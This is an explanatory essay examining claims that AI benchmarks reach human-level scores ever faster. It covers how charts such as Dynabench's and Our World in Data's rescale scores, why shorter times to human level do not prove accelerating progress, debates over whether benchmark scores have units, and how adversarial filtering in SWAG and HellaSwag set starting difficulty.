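# Are AI benchmarks saturating ever faster? How the answer depends on which benchmarks are chosen

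## The claim and the charts behind it

Artificial intelligence researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be sorting photographs into categories, answering questions about passages of text, or solving programming problems. The best score on a benchmark, often called the state of the art, is the highest result reported for any system up to a given date. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is a measured or estimated score for people on the same tasks.

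Since about 2020, the claim that AI systems reach the human baseline on new benchmarks in less and less time has spread through research papers, the press and official reports. It usually comes with a chart in which each line shows the best scores on one benchmark climbing toward a horizontal line that marks human performance. The oldest lines climb slowly and most of the newer ones climb steeply. The relevant measure is the time to human level, meaning the time from a benchmark's release until the best score first reaches its human baseline. The steepening lines alone are not enough to show that AI itself is progressing faster and faster, though many readers take them as a sign of it. The conclusions they support depend a good deal on which dozen or so benchmarks the chart includes.

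### Human level and saturation

Writers on this subject use "saturation" for two different events. In the stricter sense, a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores bunch so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses this definition. Other writers call a benchmark saturated when models reach the human baseline, which can happen well before saturation in the stricter sense or after it.

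Two cases from Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) show the difference between stalled progress and passing the human baseline. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best system had an accuracy of 91% in 2021, and a year of further work added 0.1 percentage points. Progress had nearly stopped, regardless of how well people do on the test. On the Visual Question Answering Challenge, where systems answer open questions about pictures, the best model reached 84.3%, above the human baseline of about 80%, and nominally still had about 15 points left to gain.

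Saturation in the strict sense can be measured without a human score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines an index based on the scores of the top five models. The spread between those scores and the number of items in the test determine a normalised range R, and the index is exp(−R²). When the five models score the same, R is zero and the index is 1. The index falls toward zero as their scores diverge, and values of 0.9 and above count as very high saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) applies a saturation index to 60 benchmarks and finds higher average values for the older ones.

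In the best-known chart, "saturating" has the looser meaning, that the best systems were starting to surpass human performance. Captions in this literature about benchmarks saturating ever faster therefore usually rest on data about the human baseline, which don't show whether the top models have become indistinguishable.

### From a complaint about tests to a picture of progress

The claim is slightly older than the chart. In September 2020, Facebook's AI laboratory launched Dynabench, a web platform where people write test questions while a live model tries to answer them, and keep the questions that fool it. Meta AI's announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), justified the platform by saying that benchmarks "have been saturating faster and faster", especially in language processing. It reported that researchers took about 18 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of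 handwritten digits from 1998. Surpassing people took about six years on ImageNet and about one on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

The chart followed in April 2021, when *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) described the platform to researchers. Its first figure plotted six benchmarks: MNIST, ImageNet, GLUE, the speech test Switchboard, and two versions of SQuAD, a reading test. Scores were rescaled so that each test's first result was minus one and human performance was zero. According to the paper, machine learning models "used to take decades" to pass human performance but now routinely did so within a few years. Only MNIST and Switchboard, which dates from 1992, were old enough by then for "decades" to apply.

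Kiela and his co-authors offered the figure as evidence that the tests had failed, not as good news about AI. They wrote that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples, partly because the benchmarks contained accidental regularities that made them too easy. They proposed a test that keeps changing as models improve. Kiela repeated the complaint in a 2022 *Science* feature on the problem. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *Computers Ace IQ Tests But Still Make Dumb Mistakes*, he recalls that benchmarks "made it look like our models were already better than humans", but that everyone in the field knew otherwise.

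*Science* printed the chart with that feature, and by then it had a second use. *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), an update by Kiela and three colleagues on the blog of Contextual AI, the company he had co-founded, notes that scientists and publications had adopted the chart "as a quick way to demonstrate the accelerating progress in AI". Kiela and his colleagues did not object to this use, but they called the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and drew new ones, this time with benchmarks for language models.

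After systems had beaten GLUE within a year, and its replacement SuperGLUE faster still, researchers responded with much harder tests and began to test models with few or no worked examples to learn from. The update describes the result as "comparatively less steep curves, albeit slightly", an observation that later users of the chart tend to leave out. The pace of solving therefore fell a little between the language tests of 2018 and 2019 and the ones that came next. Kiela and his colleagues concluded from the combined plot that the time from a test's introduction to its solution differed significantly from what it had been "before the AI revolution", which is a more modest claim than a continuing speed-up.

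Our World in Data, a publisher of charts on long-run global trends, put the combined data online in April 2024 as *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. This is probably the version most non-specialists have seen. It covers twelve benchmarks, each labeled with an ability, with results from 1998 to 2023.

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Name on the chart |
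|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Handwriting recognition |
| Switchboard | Transcribe spoken conversation | Speech recognition |
| ImageNet | Assign pictures to predefined classes | Image recognition |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer questions from a passage of text | Reading comprehension |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, with some questions that the passage does not answer | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions |
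| GLUE | Several language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Language understanding |
| SuperGLUE | A harder set of language tasks | Nuanced language interpretation |
| HellaSwag | Predict how a described scene continues | Predictive reasoning |
| MMLU | Answer questions from many academic subjects | General knowledge tests |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level maths word problems | Math problem-solving |
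| HumanEval | Write code that solves programming problems | Code generation |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Solve tasks on which earlier models did worse than people | Complex reasoning |

Official reports also used the chart. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written for governments by experts from many countries, included a version that kept the six tests of 2021 and added newer ones, among them MMLU and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The section heading said that general-purpose AI "has advanced increasingly rapidly". The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, includes the chart again, with a caption saying that on "some recent benchmarks" models went from poor performance to surpassing people within a short time. The surrounding text calls progress "rapid" but leaves out "increasingly". *Robustness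 as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) cites the full report for the statement that benchmarks have become increasingly saturated.

The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index has its own chart, which plots eleven tests from 2012 to 2025. It shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% above that baseline. ImageNet, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and MMLU reappear. The newer lines include GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) and OSWorld (operating a computer).

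The text around this chart makes bolder claims than the Dynabench paper does. One chapter highlight reads, "Evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The evidence beside it is a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. That gain is large, but the exam is not saturated. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), which draws on the exam's results page as it stood in June 2026, puts frontier systems (the most capable ones of the day) above 40% and still below human level. A few pages after the highlight, the same chapter of the AI Index gives a longer timescale than months, stating that harder tests remain useful "for only a few years".

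### Three claims in one picture

Three separate claims travel with these charts, and writers often slide from one to the next within a paragraph. They need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that AI systems solve new tests quickly. Checking this for one benchmark requires only its release date, a human baseline and the date on which the best score reached that baseline. The Safety Report's example is MATH, a set of mathematics problems that runs from primary-school exercises to questions for olympiad winners. Systems scored around 5% when it appeared in 2021. Three years later OpenAI's model o1 reached 94.8%, about the score of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These scores are enough to show quick progress on MATH, but a general claim about "new tests" needs a list of benchmarks that includes those systems have not solved. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026)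 makes the narrower claim that where AI systems cross expert baselines, they do so quickly. This excludes every benchmark on which they have not crossed one.

*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the Dynabench team, makes the further claim that systems solve new tests faster than they solved earlier ones. It says benchmarks have been "saturating with increasing speed", taking several years for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet but about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Evidence for this claim should compare tests that are alike in most respects other than their date, but the slow group here consists of image and speech tests and the fast group entirely of tests of written language. The comparison would also have to hold constant how far the best system stood below people at the start and how researchers arrived at the human score. And it would have to include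 recent tests that are still unsolved, since a benchmark from last year can only enter a list of solved ones with a time of a year or less.

Larger samples help with some of this. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), an early attempt at a census, distinguishes benchmarks that improved steadily, stalled, or stalled and then jumped. But a larger sample isn't enough to show that saturation is accelerating. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* finds that older tests are more saturated than younger ones, which would be expected whether each generation of tests saturates at the same speed or faster than the last.

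Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says in a highlight that "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever". It supports this with one-year gains on three tests introduced in 2023: 18.8 percentage points on MMMU, which mixes text and images; 48.9 points on GPQA; and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, from 4.4% to 71.7%. These gains are fast, but the highlight gives no figures for older benchmarks, so it doesn't show that progress is faster than before.

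The strongest claim is that AI progress is accelerating. *Quo Vadis?* argues that because models have repeatedly made benchmarks obsolete, the timeline of benchmarks has become an "indirect indicator of accelerating AI capabilities". But how long a benchmark lasts also depends on how far below people the best system starts. Suppose that AI ability rises by a constant ten units a year on some fixed scale. A test with a starting gap of 100 units will last ten years, and a test with a gap of 20 will last two. If the tests with small gaps happen to come later, the chart will steepen even though the rate of progress hasn't changed. A chart can also hide a real acceleration. If ability speeds up to 20 units a year while test makers double the gap from 100 units to 200, each new test will still last ten years, and the chart will show no change.

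Evidence for acceleration therefore has to come from a measure whose units represent the same amount of progress in every year, with at least three readings to show a change in the rate. The 2026 AI Index describes the pace of improvement on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld as "rapidly accelerating", but its example, a rise on SWE-bench Verified from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, has only two readings. Comparing it with the previous edition's larger rise, from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, does not reliably show a slowdown either, because the two editions do not seem to scale the scores in the same way and any test leaves less to gain near the top.

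### When a test takes the name of an ability

Few readers of a chart of benchmark scores know what HellaSwag is, so Our World in Data assigned each benchmark to a domain. It says it reviewed each test's primary focus to do this, and it published its reasons. MNIST became "handwriting recognition" because systems have to recognise and classify handwritten digits. HellaSwag became "predictive reasoning" because they have to predict the logical continuation of a given context. BIG-Bench Hard became "complex reasoning" because its tasks call for creative thinking as well as logic. The data file lists the twelve series by ability and gives the benchmark names only in the notes.

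The labels make the chart easier to read, but they also make it seem to show more than it does. MNIST contains only single handwritten digits, so a system can be nearly perfect on it and still be unable to read a postcard. Labelling its line "handwriting recognition" makes a result about digits look like a result about handwriting in general. The problem is worse for "predictive reasoning", because it is much less clear what the general ability would be or how anyone would test people for it. Stanford's chart partly avoids this problem by printing both names, as in "PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond)".

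In 2024, *Nature* reported on that year's AI Index under a headline saying, in effect, that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The accompanying graph had lines labelled "Reading Comprehension", "Visual Commonsense Reasoning" and so on. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024). Her general objection, which she called a mantra, was that surpassing humans on a benchmark named after an ability is different from surpassing them at the ability. She calls such names "wishful mnemonics", meaning that they describe what a dataset's makers hope it tests.

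She gives four reasons why a high score may mislead. The questions and answers may have been in the training data, which outsiders cannot check when a company keeps that data secret. The model may have seen many similar items and be matching patterns from them. It may be using a shortcut, like the system that classified skin cancers from photographs partly by whether a ruler was in the picture. Finally, models that do well on the test may not do well in the real world, even though people who do well on it tend to. Psychologists call this link between test performance and real-world performance construct validity, and in a later essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she argues that most AI benchmarks lack it.

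The Dynabench paper reports results that support her. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The best models of the time scored above 90% on two standard benchmarks for this task, SNLI and MNLI, but no higher than 50% on the later rounds of a third, ANLI. A chart of progress on "inference" would have shown a solved problem or an open one, depending on the dataset. Some of the drop was by design, since the annotators who wrote ANLI were trying to fool models of this kind. Even so, the drop makes it hard to believe that the 90% scores measured inference in general.

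It is unclear how much of a given score comes from memory or shortcuts, and the share probably differs from test to test. The Safety Report acknowledges that some models were trained on benchmark solutions, but it also points to systems that did well on olympiad problems whose solutions they could not have memorised.

Mitchell does not dispute the scores, and she calls the progress of AI astounding. She objects to inferring an ability from a score, which counts against the *Nature* headline and labels like "predictive reasoning" but does not affect the dates when scores passed human baselines. If the best score on GLUE passed the human baseline within about a year, that remains true whatever GLUE measures, and whether such times are shrinking is still an open question. Her reasons would affect the trend only if they applied more strongly to recent tests than to old ones. This is quite plausible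 for contamination, because training data drawn from much of the internet is more likely to contain the test questions than the data used to train a digit classifier in 1998.

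## How the charts turn scores into a time to human level

An error rate on telephone conversations and a percentage of correct answers in school maths have no common scale, so anyone who draws both on one chart has to convert them first. Contextual AI explains its conversion at the end of the 2023 update. For each benchmark, Kiela and his three colleagues went to the paper that introduced it and took the highest score among the systems its makers had tried. Every later score X then becomes

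(X − Human) / |Start − Human|

where Start is that first score and Human is the human baseline. The vertical bars make the denominator positive. The starting score therefore plots at −1, human performance at 0, and any system that beats people above 0. Our World in Data uses the same conversion with −100 in place of −1.

Suppose people score 90 on a test and a new model scores 85. If the best system in the benchmark's own paper scored 60, the model plots at −5/30, or −0.17, and seems to have covered most of the distance to human level. If the best system in the paper scored 80, the same model plots at −5/10, or −0.5, and seems to be only halfway there. The starting score also affects values above zero, so a later model that scores 95 would plot at +0.17 in the first case and +0.5 in the second.

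The crossing date is the same in both cases, because the formula gives zero whenever X equals Human, whatever the starting score. Every line begins at −1 and crosses at 0, so its average slope between those points is one divided by the time to human level. The starting score does affect the line's path between them. If the best score on this test is 85 after one year and 90 after two, a line with a starting score of 60 rises by 0.83 in the first year and 0.17 in the second, so progress appears to slow sharply. With a starting score of 80, the line rises by 0.5 each year, and progress appears steady.

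The distortion matters most for lines that have not yet reached zero, because they have no crossing date to use instead. In 2023 Contextual AI singled out BIG-Bench Hard as the one language test on which performance was still relatively low, judged against the original baseline and human performance. That comparison depends on how good the first systems tested on BIG-Bench Hard were, so it would have come out differently if its makers had tried only weak models.

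The formula also assumes that higher scores are better. On a test scored by errors, a system that makes more mistakes than people would appear above zero unless the chart's maker first converts error rates to accuracies.

### How precise the dates are

The dates when scores reach human level are more reliable than slopes, but the published dates are imprecise. Our World in Data's file gives only a calendar year for each result. A test that came out in January 2018 and reached human level in December 2019 gets a time of one year, and so does a test that came out in December 2018 and reached it a month later. This rounding hardly matters for MNIST, which took about 18 years, but for GLUE, which took about one, the error can be as large as the time itself.

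The early record is also thin. Across all twelve benchmarks, the file's only results from before 2009 are from 1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006. Perhaps nobody improved on the best scores in the years between, or perhaps the compilers, who relied heavily on the results website Papers With Code, missed some improvements. If they did, AI could have reached human level on an old test earlier than the chart shows, and the difference in speed between old and new tests would be somewhat smaller than it appears.

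Writers also sometimes disagree about how long systems took to reach human level on a single test. Contextual AI says SuperGLUE was saturated even faster than GLUE, which lasted a year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), citing the paper that introduced BIG-Bench, says systems reached superhuman performance on SuperGLUE within eighteen months. Both statements could be true, but writers wouldn't normally say "within eighteen months" about something that took less than a year. If the true time was close to eighteen months, SuperGLUE lasted longer than GLUE, and one of the best-known examples of ever faster saturation is a counterexample.

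### What changes along a single line

The formula uses a system's score but doesn't account for how the system was tested. Early systems on language benchmarks such as GLUE were first trained on many labelled examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 popularized testing one general model on every benchmark without further training. The tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot testing) or none (zero-shot testing).

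The second procedure is much harder for a model. On the inference test ANLI, guessing gets about a third of the answers right. Kiela and colleagues noted in 2021 that few-shot GPT-3 scored barely above that level, while trained models reached at most 50% on the later rounds. A chart of only few-shot results would therefore have shown a different line for ANLI in the same year.

Stricter testing conditions may explain some of the slight flattening that Contextual AI reported in the curves for tests after SuperGLUE. Models may have improved as fast as before, or faster, but been tested with few or no examples. Harder benchmarks arrived at about the same time as this move to zero-shot and few-shot testing, and Contextual AI did not try to separate the two effects.

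More recent changes have mostly had the opposite effect. Testers now let many models use tools, such as a program that runs code, or spend much more computation on each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models from several companies and lists entries such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", where the bracket gives the model's budget, meaning how much reasoning text it may produce before it answers. The gain is real for anyone who can pay for the computation, but a line that joins such a result to an earlier one without the extra budget mixes improvement in the models with the effect of more computation.

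The wording of the prompt can also change a score. Our World in Data's notes on BIG-Bench Hard mention chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester has the model write out intermediate steps. This can raise a score without any change to the model. Ho and colleagues point out that published results for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, both on the chart, generally come from setups that differ between models. Contextual AI itself warns that tiny changes in simple evaluation metrics can produce very different results.

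If a system with tools passes the human baseline in March, March is still a correct crossing date. But the best score reflects the most favourable testing conditions available at the time, and those conditions have changed over the years. Reaching human level in two years is therefore not an equal achievement under few-shot testing and under fine-tuning.

### Gap and speed

The trade-off between the starting gap and the speed of progress can be written as a formula. If AI systems improve at a steady rate, then

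time to human level = starting gap / speed of progress

Both quantities on the right must be measured on one scale of ability that applies to every test. Assuming such a scale exists, a benchmark with a starting gap of 30 points takes 3.75 years to reach human level when AI improves by 8 points a year. The table compares that case with four benchmarks that each take two years.

| Starting gap (points) | Speed of progress (points a year) | Time to human level (years) |
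|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |

The drop from 3.75 years to two is not enough to tell which of the last four rows is right. In the last row, AI progress has slowed to half its former speed, yet AI takes less time to reach human level on the new test than it did on the old one.

Rearranging the formula shows that the new speed divided by the old speed equals the new gap divided by the old gap, times 3.75/2. So progress has sped up only if the new gap is more than about 53% of the old one. By the same calculation, Meta AI's times for MNIST and GLUE imply faster progress only if GLUE's starting gap was more than an eighteenth of MNIST's. An eighteenfold difference is a lot to attribute to the choice of test, but nobody can rule it out by measurement without a scale for comparing the difficulty of recognising digits with that of judging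 sentences, and no such scale exists. The drop from about six years on ImageNet to one on GLUE is easier to attribute to the choice of test, because a starting gap one-sixth the size would account for it.

The conversion in the charts makes this harder to see because it sets every starting gap to exactly one. A test on which the first systems did very badly and a test on which they did nearly as well as people both start at −1. Readers can't work out the speed of improvement from the charts because they need the size of the original gap, which the charts don't show.

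The original percentages show that AI scores started 60 percentage points below human scores on one test and only ten below on another. But a percentage point doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of ability on both tests.

### Why scores jump

Ho and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, use a formula that shows how different two percentage points can be. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale and assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

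score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. α sets how steep the curve is, and it reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they range from trivial to extremely hard, α is small and the score climbs gradually as models improve. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small improvement around that level of difficulty takes a model from failing nearly all of the tasks to solving nearly all of them.

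In another example on the invented scale, AI again improves by 8 points a year, and the best system starts at 10% on two tests where people score 90%. One test has varied tasks and an α of 0.1, and the other has similar tasks and an α of 0.5. Under the formula, getting from 10% to 90% takes a capability gain of about 4.4 divided by α. That is 44 points, or five and a half years, for the varied test, and just under 9 points, or about thirteen months, for the uniform test. The varied test lasts five times as long even though the starting scores, the human baselines and the speed of AI progress are the same. If the uniform test were newer, the chart would appear to show a dramatic acceleration.

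Ho and colleagues write that each real benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulties, so quickly improving models often saturate it within several months. They estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale.

The curve is also flat at the bottom. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about as much additional capability as going from 1% to 9%, though the first gain would be invisible on most charts. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends releasing a benchmark when frontier models score between 0.1% and 10%. On the varied test above, those two scores are 47 points of capability apart, or nearly six years of progress. When a model scores zero, how far it still has to go could be anything. Ho and colleagues give the example of the first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,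 although GPT-2 was much more capable. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem at a higher score, since a model that guesses at random still gets about 25% when there are four options.

Long tasks can make the curve steeper still. Lewis (2026) explains why in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, using software tasks that consist of many small steps. If a model has to get every step right, its chance of finishing is its success rate on one step raised to the power of the number of steps. With 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time finishes 12% of the tasks. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A modest gain in reliability on each step can therefore produce a large rise in the benchmark score. Newer tests often consist of long tasks of this kind, so their lines may be steeper for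 a reason that has little to do with faster progress.

Scores do sometimes rise suddenly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* gives the example of "stagnation followed by burst" on a benchmark called PROTEINS. Similar difficulty could explain such a burst, but so could a better new method, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

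### Do benchmark scores have units?

The gap-and-speed model works only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that this isn't true of most benchmarks. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and a model's score is the share it completes. The designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so ten points gained early may represent far more or far less progress than ten points gained late.

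Her main example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its original three tiers. Suppose a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one did, a jump of 20 percentage points. A new training method could have made models much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems could resemble each other and all require one skill that the last model lacked. To find out, someone has to look at which problems the model solved. She argues that by then the benchmark has become a collection of useful test cases and no longer works as a measuring scale.

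Lizka still thinks scores are good for roughly ranking models and for recording milestones, such as whether any model can do a certain thing yet. She considers them bad evidence for claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, or that AI is more than halfway to some goal. She has fewer concerns about measures whose units exist outside the test, such as the profit an AI agent makes or the length of the tasks it can complete. She says she has no real background in benchmarking and did not vet the post carefully, but the argument doesn't depend on her authority, and Lewis develops it at greater length from the theory of measurement.

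Lewis points out that one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a benchmark point is the same amount of improvement anywhere on its scale. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better. He observes that schools know this and turn exam marks into passes, fails and rankings before using them.

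Several readers of Lizka's post disagreed, at least in part. One argued that the percentage of correct answers is a fairly natural measure when people already use the test to judge each other's skill. Employers sort applicants by such scores, and it seems to work passably. This reader thought the best available measure would be the percentage of people whom a model outperforms on a task. That is a reasonable defence of comparing models with people, but a percentile is only a rank. A move from the 50th percentile to the 60th may take much less additional skill than a move from the 89th to the 99th, so percentiles cannot measure how fast models' skill is growing.

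Another reader proposed an Elo system, like the one that rates chess players. It would treat each benchmark as a set of contests between pairs of models, and a model's rating would depend on which others it beats. The reader conceded that this discards the size of each win, so it needs many benchmarks to work. Lewis accepts that such ratings can have real units, the odds of winning, but objects that these units measure something other than ability. The pupil with six right answers has odds of 3 to 2 of getting a question right, and the pupil with four has odds of 2 to 3. The first pupil's odds are 2.25 times as good, but that doesn't make her 2.25 times as good at maths.

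In a third reply, the reader suspected that even if an analyst chose a distorted scale on which past progress formed a straight line, extending the line might still predict the next few results, and asked for a counterexample. None of Lizka's arguments rules this out, and a scale can be useful for forecasts without having natural units. But the straight line would not be evidence that progress was steady rather than accelerating, because the analyst chose the scale to make progress look steady.

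In response to the critique, Clara Torres Latorre pointed to research on general scales for AI abilities, which she likened to an IQ test as opposed to a school exam. The scale that Ho and colleagues built is of this kind. Lewis has doubts about these scales too. He argues that when a scale is fitted to many benchmarks, the size of a unit depends on the curve that the researchers assume. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the S-shaped curve, and the two versions explain 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. He considers that choice minor, because the broad trend would look much the same under either curve. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or coding, follows a curve of the same shape. If the shape changes from easier to harder benchmarks, a steady rise on the common scale could hide an acceleration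 or a slowdown.

One commenter told Lewis that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Another objected that temperature is a messier example than he thinks, because thermometers built on different physical principles agree only at the points where their makers set them to agree. Scientists worked around this by building models, checking whether they predicted anything useful, and correcting them. Lewis gives a similar account of early thermometers, but he thinks measuring AI has further to go, partly because it lacks fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

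He notes that people can often say which of two gaps is larger, even when they have no unit for either. Most would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, and that the gap between the United States and North Korea is larger. Similarly, one might judge that one model was a bigger advance in ability than another. Such judgements can support a claim that progress was much faster in one period than in another, but they are too coarse to show that it sped up by 20%.

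### Which claims about crossing dates survive

The argument about units barely affects crossing dates, because a crossing depends only on the order of scores. If a benchmark is rescaled in any way that keeps higher scores above lower ones, the best score still passes the human baseline on the same day. The time to human level is then measured in years, which are natural units. A crossing is also the sort of milestone that Lizka allows.

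These times can also be compared with each other without a common scale for the scores. If models took six years to reach human level on ImageNet and one year on GLUE, they got there faster on GLUE, whatever a point on either test is worth. Likewise, a claim that the times in some list of benchmarks have become shorter can be true or false of that list without a common scale.

Shorter times to human level don't show that AI progress is getting faster unless the starting gaps are measured in a shared unit. Claims based on the height of an unfinished line have the same problem. A benchmark at −0.2 on the chart is four-fifths of the way from its starting score to human level, but that doesn't predict when the remaining fifth will close. *The Benchmark Ceiling* gives another reason for caution. As models improve, the easy items no longer distinguish between them, so score changes near the top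 depend on a shrinking share of the test.

When a benchmark mixes different kinds of task, even the order in which it ranks models can depend on the mix. Lizka notes that some models solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than their rivals but more of its hardest ones, so their ranking depends on how many problems of each kind the test contains. The mix can also affect when a model overtakes people. If people average 80% on a test, a model can pass them by scoring 100% on half of the items and 62% on the other half. It may still be well behind people on that second half, in which case it would have overtaken them later on a test with more items of that kind.

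Crossing dates also depend on when companies release their models. Lewis imagines a company with a far better model ready, which it can either release all at once on 1 January 2027 or lead up to with a hundred small upgrades before then. He uses the example to show why a ranking of models is a poor measure of speed, but it applies to crossing dates too. With the small upgrades, a model could reach human level on a benchmark months earlier, even though the company's best model is the same in both cases. A few months matter much more for a test that lasts a year than for one that lasts a decade, and the tests that last a year are the ones people cite as evidence of a speed-up.

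## How hard a benchmark is when it is released

The charts set every starting gap to one, but its actual size depends heavily on the people who build the benchmark. They choose the questions, can throw out those that current models answer correctly, and decide when the test is hard enough to publish. Most aim a little beyond what the best systems can do at the time.

A question helps rank models only if some of them answer it correctly and others don't. If ten models take a test and k of them answer a question correctly, that question separates k × (10 − k) pairs of models, which is 9 pairs if one model succeeds, 25 if five do, and none if all ten succeed or all ten fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores on a benchmark usually cluster near the minimum, climb, and then bunch near the maximum. The benchmark separates models well only in the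 middle stage. Makers who want a test to last therefore make most of the questions too hard for current models, but include enough easier ones to produce a ranking.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. The team hoped it would stay relevant for the next few generations of models. For most of the time they were building it, they required that at least one of four versions of GPT-4 get each question wrong. Near the end, they replaced one of the four with the older GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier, so that smaller models would get informative scores too.

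Benchmark makers also want people to use their tests. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) observes that reports on new models stopped including BIG-Bench Hard once the best models scored above 90%. AI companies may also favour tests that last year's model failed and this year's model passes, because the improvement makes a good announcement. Some of these companies build or pay for tests. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts that OpenAI financed FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to nearly all of its problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. The two organisations said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. This doesn't show that anyone picked an easy target, but the people who decide how hard a benchmark is at release sometimes have an interest in how models score on it.

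### SWAG and HellaSwag

The most systematic way to set the gap is adversarial filtering, which means building a benchmark by keeping only the items that existing models get wrong. *SWAG* (2018) introduced a version of it for a test in which a model reads the caption of a video and picks what happens next from four endings. One ending is the real next caption. The makers produced the other three as follows:

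1. They had a language model write far more wrong endings than they needed.
2. They split the questions at random into two parts and trained a group of simple classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, they replaced the generated endings that the classifiers spotted easily.
4. They repeated this with new splits until the classifiers' accuracy stopped falling. It went from 60% to close to chance.
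5. Human checkers removed generated endings that seemed realistic.

The best language model at the time scored 59% on the resulting benchmark and people scored 88%, a starting gap of 29 points. By the end of that year, Google's BERT had scored above 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. When they hid the caption and showed only the four endings, BERT still scored 74.8%, enough to close more than half of SWAG's starting gap. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the previous best model had scored on intact questions. BERT had apparently learned to recognise the style of machine-written sentences, which the simple classifiers had missed.

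HellaSwag used the same procedure with stronger models. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the endings, and the large version of BERT filtered them. Zellers and his co-authors found that they could adjust the difficulty by changing the length of the endings. On how-to articles from the website WikiHow, filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. They chose two sentences, a length at which BERT still got most questions wrong but people found them almost trivial. Filtering also made the questions based on video captions hard for people, who scored only 60% until several rounds of human checking raised their accuracy to 94%.

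On the finished HellaSwag, BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. BERT had trailed people by only a point or two on SWAG, a similar task, but the gap grew to 48 points because the makers had rebuilt the test around BERT's weaknesses. HellaSwag also lasted much longer than SWAG, which had lasted a few months. Contextual AI called HellaSwag "basically solved" in 2023, four years after its release. Plotting only these two tests would make AI progress seem to have slowed.

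### How much filtering alone can change

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how filtering affects existing tests. They filtered each of four datasets 18 times, using a different model each time. The method trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and removes every question that enough of the classifiers answer correctly.

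On the inference test MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about a third. A benchmark maker could have published either version on the same day, and the starting scores would have differed by around 40 points even though AI was equally capable.

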